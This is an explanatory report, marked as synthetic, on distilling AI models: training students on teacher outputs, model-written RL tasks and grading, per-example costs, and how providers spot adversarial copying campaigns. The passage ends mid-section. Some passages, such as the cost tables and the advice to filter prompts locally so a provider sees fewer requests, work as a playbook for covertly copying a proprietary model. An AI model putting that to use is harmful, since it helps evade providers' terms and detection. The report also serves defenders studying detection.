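# Synthetic data and reinforcement learning prompts as ways to copy a model's capabilities, and how providers can detect and limit them

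## Training one model on another's outputs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A company that can only send requests to a competitor's model can also train its own model on the replies, or have the competitor's model write exercises and mark the results. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned of industrial-scale distillation campaigns by companies based in China. *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, from Intelligence Community News, reports that the warning also recognises distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique. To stop the copying without losing ordinary customers, a provider first has to know what a copier gains from each request.

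### How language models learn, and how customers reach them

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

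Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send requests and receive text, but they never receive the weights, however many requests they make. For that reason, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, as a way around companies' defences against weight theft.

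Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, including much of the public internet. Post-training then refines the model, mainly by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An RL task consists of a prompt and a way to score attempts, such as a known answer, a suite of software tests or a rubric (a list of criteria). When no simple program can do the scoring, another model can act as judge.

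Help from a stronger model in one training phase can also improve the results of the others. CNAS notes that a model with good SFT can solve more of the problems it meets in RL, so it learns from more advanced examples, and developers can then build the resulting skills into the next round of pre-training.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators on compressing many models into one. The paper treats a trained network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second network can learn. If the knowledge is instead identified with the weights, it is hard to see how it could move to a network of a different shape. The outputs also carry information about how the model generalises, because they include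 the relative probabilities of wrong answers. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot.

Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Very small probabilities hardly affect training, so they first flattened the distribution. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities by

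$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value brings the small probabilities up to a size from which the student can learn. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network, trained to match the large one's soft targets as well, made 74. The researchers then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single number, the student's general tendency to answer "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's small doubts about other digits.

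For a language model the same idea applies at every token. Write $s$ for the prompt, $t_{<j}$ for the tokens before position $j$, $V$ for the vocabulary, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, summed over the $J$ positions of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid s, t_{<j}) \, \log \frac{q(k \mid s, t_{<j})}{p(k \mid s, t_{<j})}.$$

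The sum is zero when student and teacher agree on every probability and positive otherwise. Someone who has only a text $\hat{t}$ that the teacher wrote can use a simpler loss, the cross-entropy on that text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p(\hat{t}_j \mid s, \hat{t}_{<j}).$$

This is ordinary SFT on examples generated by the teacher. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.07 to "Sydney" and 0.02 to "Melbourne" after "The capital of Australia is". The first loss gives the student all of these probabilities, plus one for every other token in the vocabulary, while the second gives it only the word "Canberra".

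Training on a teacher's text without access to its probabilities need not be a severe handicap. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared the two kinds of training in machine translation. For word-level distillation, the student trained on the original sentences and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each word. For sequence-level distillation, the teacher translated the source sentences, and the student trained with plain cross-entropy on the translations the teacher rated highest among those a search found. The text-only method did better than word-level distillation on English to German, and the two did about equally well on Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

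Kim and Rush found that a student model could learn from a single teacher translation of each sentence, even though that translation represented little of what the teacher could have written. For German to English, the translation the teacher produced by always choosing its most likely next word carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. They hypothesized that a small student does better to learn only the region around the teacher's most likely translation than to use its limited capacity on every translation the teacher might have produced. An API customer is at a slight disadvantage by comparison, because the service usually returns a random sample rather than the teacher's top-rated output.

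The two losses also have the same aim. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from his course on post-training, goes through the algebra. The cross-entropy between teacher and student equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy,

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

and nothing done to the student changes $H(q)$. If the text is a fair draw from the teacher's distribution, then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, averaged over many draws, pulls the student towards the same point as a full match over whole texts would. The difference lies in the cost. Hinton and colleagues observed that soft targets carry much more information per example and vary less from one example to the next, so a student can often manage with far less data. A provider that withholds its probabilities makes copying more expensive, in exchanges, without making it impossible.

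Outsiders normally have only the text a model produces, since an API built to return text need not reveal the probabilities behind it. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) found no evidence that distillers obtain these probabilities token by token, or that they obtain full hidden reasoning, the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two months later, reports that several developers did recover some reasoning traces from its model Claude. These traces are also text, and a copier uses them like any other text. Matching probabilities is also difficult because the student and teacher must divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies usually do not. Lambert says this is partly why the method thrives within a single company's family of models.

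A student trained on a fixed set of teacher text learns to continue the teacher's writing, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to contexts the training text never covered. Lambert borrows a result from the study of imitation learning, in which a student that errs at a rate $\epsilon$ per step can accumulate loss that grows as $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps, but only as $\epsilon L$ when the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. He offers this as an analogy for language models, not a theorem about them. Developers address the problem in their own models with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher rates every token by the probability it would have given that token. An API customer lacks the probabilities for this but can ask the teacher to grade a finished attempt. A single grade is much coarser than a rating for every token,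 but it applies to the student's own work, so a copier may want grades as well as answers.

### With and without permission

This mathematics is the same whether or not the teacher's owner agreed to the training. The usual terms for the two cases, authorised and adversarial distillation, come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. According to the Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), developers use authorised distillation to make smaller versions of their flagship models or to adapt models to fields such as the life sciences. It takes place within one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. Adversarial distillation is done without the owner's permission, usually on a large scale, and can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. The Forum explains that access is often covert or indirect, that the copier sees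 only the teacher's outputs, and that the training often breaks the developer's terms of use.

Much distillation is authorised. CNAS mentions Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions with public weights, and OpenAI, which offers distillation tools to business customers. CNAS defines adversarial distillation more narrowly than the Forum does, covering only copying for foreign adversaries of the United States or for entities under their jurisdiction or direction. This definition would exclude an American company that secretly distilled an American rival's model. Such a case is plausible. Sokhansanj recalls that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and called it a general practice among AI companies.

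Whether a customer may train a model on another's outputs depends on the customer and the contract, so a provider cannot tell from the request alone. For example, a prompt that contains a physics problem, a worked solution and a rubric, and asks for a score out of ten, might come from a tutoring company, a university testing its own grading software, or a developer whose student model just wrote the solution. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method on its list also has benign uses and calls this a significant technical challenge for detection. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a harmless-looking prompt suggests distillation when it is part of a pattern, with variations arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

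### What a queried model can supply

A copier can get four things from a teacher: answers, RL tasks, grades, and cleaned versions of data it already has. CNAS also counts four methods but divides them differently. It counts reasoning traces separately, although in training they are part of the answer, and it groups answers and newly written tasks together as synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model wrote. Separating tasks from answers matters to a provider because the copier uses them so differently.

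Someone copying a model trains the student to imitate the teacher's answers, with or without reasoning traces, mostly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If they have enough answers, they can also add them to the student's pre-training data.

RL tasks are used in the later phase. The teacher writes a problem and a way to check solutions, and the student then practises on its own. The student may never see a solution by the teacher, so it can arrive at methods the teacher did not use.

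Grades are used in the same phase, as the reward. How capable a grader the copier needs depends on the task. In CNAS's example, checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, but judging whether someone has translated an entire codebase into another programming language with every interconnected feature intact takes a very capable model. Model grades are also cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that one human judgement of preference between answers costs between one and ten dollars or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent.

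Cleaning is the least conspicuous of the four methods and can be used at every stage of training. The copier sends text it already has, and the teacher removes duplicates and junk before pre-training, or finds subtle reasoning errors in examples meant for SFT. The teacher's capability is passed on through its selection of text, and the teacher may have written almost none of the final text itself.

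A single developer may use another company's model for all of these purposes. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the Chinese company Zhipu had used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, judge model outputs, and filter and clean training data.

The number of requests differs widely between the four because one exchange contributes more to the student's capability in some than in others. An answer gives the copier one training example. The well-known public datasets of this sort in Lambert's list range from 52,000 prompts for Stanford Alpaca in 2023 to 1.2 million for OpenThoughts 3 in 2025. An RL task contributes more, since the student can attempt it repeatedly on the copier's own computers without calling the teacher again. Anthropic says a copier needs "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for RL. If the teacher also has to grade the attempts, the number of requests grows with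 each attempt. With 20,000 tasks and eight attempts at each, every pass through the tasks takes 160,000 grades. For cleaning, the number of requests grows with the amount of data to be cleaned. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June 2026 to Zhipu, and most of them served to clean outputs that Zhipu had already collected.

These uses also produce different traffic. Answer collection tends to involve varied questions in one field and long replies. Task writing produces problems with tests or answer keys attached, and may take only a modest number of requests. Grading requests would probably repeat the same rubric with a different attempt each time, and the reply may be just a number. In cleaning, the developer sends long passages of someone else's text and gets back a verdict or a lightly edited copy. A volume limit designed for answer collection could let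 through a developer who needs only twenty thousand good tasks, and a filter for long worked solutions would not detect a model being used as a judge.

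## Collecting a model's answers as training data

The Frontier Model Forum notes that training a student on a teacher's answers spares the copier from curating training data by hand. Published projects filter the answers and remove duplicates before training. These steps and the choice of prompts largely determine the yield per query, which is how much one exchange contributes to the student's capability. A copier with a higher yield needs fewer exchanges, so the provider has less activity to notice.

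### From a question to a trained student

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to build a good reasoning model from as few examples as possible. Their paper, *s1*, gives a count for every stage, which makes the project easy to follow. They used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking as the teacher, through its API. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba had already post-trained and published.

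They began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half were maths problems from websites, and the rest included questions from science olympiads, law-school admission tests and Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics. Someone without such a collection can have a model write the prompts. For *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 tasks by hand. They repeatedly showed OpenAI's GPT-3 eight tasks, six of their own and two it had produced earlier, and let it continue the list. They ended up with 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 and judged that 92% described a valid task.

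The best prompts are a little too hard for the student. It learns almost nothing from a question it can already answer, and if the teacher can't answer the question either, the copier has paid for a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues first dropped questions with API errors or broken formatting, which left 51,581. They then gave each one to the student and to a smaller model from the same family, and discarded every question that either could solve, leaving 24,496. They also used the length of the teacher's reasoning as a sign of difficulty, assuming that harder problems take longer.

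They also wanted variety, since a second question of the same kind adds less than the first. They sorted the remaining questions by field, from number theory to thermodynamics. For most of the final set, they picked a field at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long reasoning, until the set had 1,000 questions.

To test whether careful selection helped, they trained the same student on other selections. The hardest maths test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American contest for strong high-school students. The student solved 50.0% of them after training on the chosen thousand examples, 36.7% after training on a random thousand, and 26.7% after training on a thousand chosen only for diversity, which was the same as its score before training. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one problem more than the chosen thousand, but took 394 GPU-hours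 instead of 7. With only 30 problems, the smaller gaps could easily be chance. On a broader set of maths problems and on doctoral-level science questions, the selections differed by a few points, mostly within the margin of error. The case for careful selection is therefore strong for very hard maths and weaker elsewhere.

Muennighoff and colleagues bought a single answer to each question, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers collected about 600,000 reasoning examples this way, using a partly trained version of their own reasoning model as the teacher. They checked some answers with simple rules and had a second model, DeepSeek-V3, compare others with a reference answer. They also discarded answers that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages. Repeated sampling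 helps most on problems the teacher solves only some of the time. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one correct solution.

It is less clear how much correctness matters. Only 53.6% of the thousand solutions in the s1 set were correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues left the wrong ones in because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. A week after releasing their model, they kept the same questions but replaced all the solutions with DeepSeek-R1's. The share of correct solutions rose to 63.0%, and the student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The new teacher also reasoned differently, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from having fewer errors. They also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher, and the student did worse than with DeepSeek-R1.

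Reasoning makes up most of the text in such an example, and the student needs all of it. In one test, Muennighoff and colleagues limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74% of them. The student's AIME 2024 score fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. It also wrote about 21,000 tokens per problem instead of 7,000, because too few of its training examples contained reasoning that reached an answer. This is one reason providers hide or summarise reasoning traces.

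Removing duplicates is the simplest stage. Wang and colleagues added a new instruction only if it scored below 0.7 for overlap with every earlier one, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words the two shared. Muennighoff and colleagues also removed duplicates, as well as questions that shared a run of eight words with one of their tests, so that the student model could not score well by having memorized the test. Someone copying a model can also avoid paying for repeated answers by removing duplicate prompts before sending them.

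Fine-tuning is the last step and is cheap. Training the s1 student for five passes through its thousand examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates the cost at a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices.

### Style and ability

Early results made copying a model look cheap. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a simplified version of the Self-Instruct procedure to obtain 52,000 instructions and answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500. Training Meta's LLaMA 7B on them, which produced the Alpaca model, cost less than $100. Five of the paper's authors then compared replies from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each. They preferred Alpaca's reply 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. But Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example,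 it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

Later that spring, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that student models like Alpaca had mostly learned to sound like their teachers. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their main dataset consisted of replies that people had already posted online, so they did not have to query ChatGPT for it. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On tests of knowledge and coding, however, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and more data of the same kind did not help.

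The students closely imitated ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT, asked the same question again, did so 83% of the time. Raters without expert knowledge rated the students' answers highly because they were confident and orderly. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. Training on answers that go beyond what the student knows may teach it to guess.

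The researchers also found that narrower copying worked better. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short trivia questions with answers, modelled on ten examples from a test called Natural Questions. A 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 on that test before training, 15 after training on the far larger, general collection of conversations, and 27 after training on the 6,000 targeted examples. ChatGPT scored 31. Some of the gain may come from format, because the test requires an exact match and the targeted examples had the same terse style as its answers.

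The reasoning models of 2025 were harder to dismiss as imitations of style, because they were scored on correct answers rather than raters' impressions. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 examples. It did not use reinforcement learning on them, though it expected that doing so would improve them further. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, it scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

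That contrast suggests how the 2023 objection and the 2025 results can both be right. Long reasoning involves habits such as checking a step or going back to try another approach. A student model can learn these from text, much as it learns a tone of voice, and they lead to more correct answers in competition maths. They help less with a chemistry question that depends on a fact the student never learned. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly suggest that the student had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, and that a thousand examples were enough to activate it. If so, the 2025 results are partly due to the student's pre-training rather than the copying. Gudibande and colleagues had also found that a larger starting model improved results far more than extra imitation data did.

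### How many examples a student needs

Adding more examples to the early datasets for general instruction-following soon brought little improvement. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on subsets of their data and found that its performance nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Published reasoning datasets differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand. Two of the figures below are counts from Muennighoff and colleagues and *DeepSeek-R1*, and the other three are approximate sizes from Lambert.

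| Dataset | Examples or prompts | Tokens in total | Tokens for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
| s1 (2025) | 1,000 | 4.7 million | 4,700 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 804,745 | 4.3 billion | 5,400 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 8,300 |

Over two years, the typical example grew from a paragraph to many pages. The s1 set has less total text than Alpaca's, but only a fiftieth as many examples.

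It is hard to tell how much DeepSeek gained by training on 800,000 examples instead of a thousand. Muennighoff and colleagues compared the 32-billion-weight student that DeepSeek trained on the full set with the second version of s1, which was trained on a thousand solutions from DeepSeek-R1. On the 2025 AIME, the second s1 model scored 50.0% and DeepSeek's student scored 49.6%. Their scores on GPQA Diamond were within two points of each other. On the 2024 AIME, the second s1 model scored 56.7%, while DeepSeek's student scored 58.3% in the s1 comparison but 72.6% according to DeepSeek.

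The comparison is not quite even, because the s1 student started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already taught to follow instructions. The tests also covered only maths and science. DeepSeek's set included 211,000 coding examples and 178,000 general ones, such as creative writing and role-playing, and AIME scores do not measure those skills. It seems that about a thousand excellent examples can bring out one skill that a strong student nearly has, and that a copier who wants a model good at many things needs far more.

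For 2026, there is better evidence of how much text copiers take than of how much they need. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies amount to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. If the companies took equal shares, each would have 12 to 31 times as much text as the whole DeepSeek-R1 set. They may have discarded much of it or used it for other purposes. As CNAS acknowledges, measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

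### Bringing the data and buying the improvement

A copier who already has text can use the teacher to rewrite it as well as clean it. Wang and colleagues did an early version of this with training data that GPT-3 had written for itself. A reviewer found only 58% of the outputs in a sample correct and acceptable, so they kept the instructions and inputs, had a better OpenAI model rewrite all the outputs, and trained GPT-3 on the result. In human evaluation, it did 10% better than the model trained on the original data. By then, adding more data of the original quality improved almost nothing. The second version of s1 also paired the old questions with new solutions, and the resulting student was much better.

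Rewriting can also add reasoning to data that had none. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using DeepSeek-V3 to write a possible line of thought before the answer for some tasks outside maths and coding.

The s1 project used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assign questions to fields and to judge whether two Qwen models had solved them, which determined which questions were too easy. Neither the labels nor the judgements went into the training set. If each judgement took one request, grading alone took about 100,000 requests, far more than the 59,029 questions sent to Google's Gemini. All the text the first s1 student trained on came from Gemini, but Claude helped select it. A provider that checks a finished model only for text from its own model would miss this kind of contribution.

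Cleaning also differs in how much the copier gains from each request, since nearly all the text is the copier's own. The gain depends on how much of the data is faulty. If one example in a hundred is faulty, the copier has to send a hundred to remove one, but if half are faulty, almost every second request removes an error.

### What a usable example costs

Suppose a copier sends 100,000 prompts and asks for four answers to each, with answers averaging 10,000 tokens. That length is realistic for answers that include reasoning, since Lambert's estimate for the three Chinese companies works out to between 9,400 and 25,000 tokens per exchange. The 400,000 answers contain 4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, they cost $100,000, or 25 cents each. The copier also pays for the tokens it sends, but these are few when it asks for long answers.

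Few copiers would train on all of this. If an answer costs $c$ and has a probability $p$ of being correct, and the copier keeps every correct one, each usable example costs $c/p$. A copier who wants only one correct answer per prompt, and buys $k$ answers to get it, pays

$$\frac{kc}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

per usable example, provided that the attempts are independent and the prompts equally hard. Suppose that half the answers are correct and that half the prompts are too easy for the student to learn from. Both assumptions are close to what Muennighoff and colleagues found: 53.6% of the solutions in their final set were correct, and the student or its smaller relative could already solve just over half of the questions they tested.

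| What the copier keeps | Usable examples | Total cost | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 400,000 | $100,000 | $0.25 |
| Every correct answer | 200,000 | $100,000 | $0.50 |
| One correct answer per prompt | 93,750 | $100,000 | $1.07 |
| The same, dropping easy prompts after buying the answers | 46,875 | $100,000 | $2.13 |
| The same, dropping easy prompts before buying the answers | 46,875 | $50,000 | $1.07 |

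The copier gets the same number of examples in the last two rows, but one costs twice as much as the other. A careful copier first tests whether a prompt is too easy, because that requires only the student, which runs on the copier's own computers. The copier can check the teacher's answer only after paying for it. Real prompts also vary in difficulty, and the teacher tends to fail most often on the hard ones, which the copier most wants, so the true cost is probably higher than the formula's estimate.

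The s1 project was expensive by this measure. The team collected all 59,029 solutions before testing whether the questions were too easy, then kept only 1,000. The solutions averaged 3,600 tokens of reasoning, so the full collection would cost about $5,300 at the same assumed price, or $5.30 per example kept. Collecting only those 1,000 would have cost less than $120. The final training run cost only tens of dollars, so nearly all the expense went to finding out which examples to use. Later copiers can avoid most of that expense because the s1 team published its data and the question list is now free.

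Wang and colleagues spent about $600 on their dataset of 82,000 examples in December 2022, or less than a cent per example. OpenAI then charged $20 per million tokens, not far below the price assumed here. Examples cost more now mainly because they are longer, since the student model learns from the reasoning as well as the answer.

None of these sums would deter a large company. The 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's set would cost about $108,000 at the assumed price, not counting the answers DeepSeek rejected, while CNAS puts a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. A copier on that scale would be selective mainly to send fewer requests. A careful copier removes easy prompts and near-duplicates on its own computers, so the provider receives fewer, harder and more varied prompts than a careless copier would send.

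## Using a model to write and grade reinforcement learning tasks

For reinforcement learning, a copier needs problems and a way to score the student's attempts, and a teacher can help with both. This kind of help is sometimes called "prompt generation for reinforcement learning", a term with two meanings. Anthropic uses it for copiers having the teacher write tens of thousands of different tasks. In the Frontier Model Forum's usage, the copier already has the prompts and sends each one to both the teacher and the student. A third model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and the copier trains the student until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

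A copier training a discriminator asks ordinary questions and stores the replies, just as they would for supervised fine-tuning. A provider that looks only for requests to write problems would miss these questions.

### How a student learns from scored attempts

When a program can score the attempts, by checking a final answer or running tests, researchers speak of RL with verifiable rewards. A common way to turn the rewards into training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The student makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its advantage is

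$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative advantage. PPO, an older method, needs a second model, typically about as large as the student, to estimate the student's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

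Suppose the student solves a task in two of eight attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean and the student learns nothing. The same happens if all eight fail. For a student that solves the task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success and one failure is

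$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Pass rate $p$ | Chance that the group carries a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.20 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.80 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 34% |

A group of attempts at a task the student solves half the time is about thirteen times as likely to carry a signal as a group at a task it solves 1% of the time. Making 64 attempts per question, as DeepSeek did in *DeepSeekMath*, raises the chance of a signal on the harder task from 8% to 47%. The extra attempts use more of the copier's computing time but send nothing extra to the teacher.

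The split also determines how much the student learns from a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proved that when $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the size of the GRPO update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, this value is 0.5 with four successes and 0.33 with one. Bay and Yearick also applied the signal formula to 215,608 maths problems that the small open model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give that model no signal.

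Public problems are mostly too easy for a stronger student model. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 public maths problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. It solved roughly 82% of them every time and never solved 6%, so it could learn from only the remaining 12%. Training on all the problems raised the model's average score across eight maths tests by 1.1 points, while training on a filtered subset raised it by 5.8.

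Developers can drop the useless groups during training. *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes sampling more prompts until every group in the batch has both successes and failures. This raised their model's score on the AIME 2024 maths test from 42 to 50. It was the last of several changes they added, so the gain might have been different if they had added it earlier. A copier with a strong student model soon needs new problems, which filtering cannot provide.

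### The teacher as task writer

A task needs more than a question and an answer when the student is an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment for the student to work in, and a system for verifying the result.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how a model can produce all three. DeepSeek used its own model, but the procedure would also work with another company's. The model receives a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer with a command line and web search. For trip planning, it collects data on hotels, restaurants and attractions, stores them in a database, and writes functions for looking things up. Then it proposes a simple task and writes one program to solve it and another to check the solution. The solving program may use only the lookup functions, so it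 cannot read the answer directly from the database. If its result fails the check, the model revises the programs until it passes. The model then makes the task harder and repeats the process.

One finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel or restaurant and keeps to a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a plan requires searching a huge number of combinations, but checking one takes only a few lines of code. DeepSeek kept the tasks its model solved at least once in a hundred attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

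A model can write tasks that it usually fails, because building a problem and its check together is easier than solving the problem afterwards. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, DeepSeek's model succeeded 12% of the time and the best closed model 62%. A developer can therefore write useful tasks without a stronger teacher model, so part of what a copier gains from using one may be saved effort.

Most of DeepSeek's tasks needed less invention. For 50,275 search tasks, a model explored an obscure subject on the web and wrote a question about it. Other models tried to answer, and DeepSeek kept the question only if the reference answer was right and all the other models' answers were wrong. For 24,667 coding tasks, DeepSeek took real bug reports from GitHub, along with programmers' fixes, and a model installed the software and got the tests running. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the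 known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu, describes more than 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages, also built from real bug reports. If a copier used a rival's model to set up such environments, the requests would look much like those of a programmer asking for help with an installation.

The requests can also be very short. In *HeaPA* (2026), the student writes new maths problems, and the teacher only decides whether each one is well posed and, if so, gives the final number. In *DAPO*, a model reworded existing questions so that each answer became a whole number. For example, if the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the reworded question would ask for $a+b+c$, which a simple program can check.

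The copier has to test each task on the student, because the teacher has no data on the student's pass rate. Asking the teacher for harder problems is not enough. Lu and colleagues took problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts and asked strong models for variations. Only 32% of the variations had a usable difficulty, and many were shallow rewrites. In their method, the teacher breaks a hard problem into easier ones, writes new versions of the easiest, and combines these into a new problem that needs the same kinds of reasoning. This raised the usable share to 43%.

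They trained gpt-oss-120b with responses limited to about 16,000 tokens, then tested it at that limit and at twice that limit. The scores are averages over eight maths tests.

| Training problems | Score at 16,000 tokens | Score at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 75.9 |
| Public problems of suitable difficulty | 67.1 | 72.0 |
| Variations requested directly | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| Problems from the new method | 69.6 | 77.4 |

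At the shorter limit, the direct variations did no better than well-chosen public problems. The new method's gain fell from 8.3 points to 1.5 when the model could reason for longer, which suggests that much of the training had taught it to finish sooner. On 47 harder competition problems, though, the gain at the longer limit was 10.9 points. Carefully written tasks therefore seem to add real ability mainly where the student is still weak.

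The same problems, without recalibration, also raised the average score of a different student, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from 72.4 to 77.9. A set of tasks can thus serve more than one student, though not equally well. When Lu and colleagues tried the same problems on a different student, about a third of them changed category among too easy, useful and too hard.

A teacher's reasoning can make tasks that are too hard for the student usable for training. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave the student part of a stronger model's reasoning on problems it always failed, then gradually withdrew the help until it solved them alone. Training on 128 such problems matched or beat ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems in average score across nine tests. A copier therefore gains a great deal per query, since it needs the teacher's reasoning on only 128 problems.

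Tasks for agents cost more to write than maths questions but are still cheap. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports that 136 attempts to generate long tasks for command-line agents cost $113.66 and produced 105 acceptable tasks, or about $1.08 per task. At that rate, 50,000 tasks would cost about $54,000, not counting the cost of testing them on the student.

### Wrong keys and weak tests

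Model-written tasks fail mostly because of faulty scoring. Lu and colleagues had three leading models check 150 of their maths problems, and all three rejected the answer key for 8% of them. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the models can make mistakes on hard problems. If 8% is about right, a set of 50,000 tasks would contain about 4,000 with wrong answer keys.

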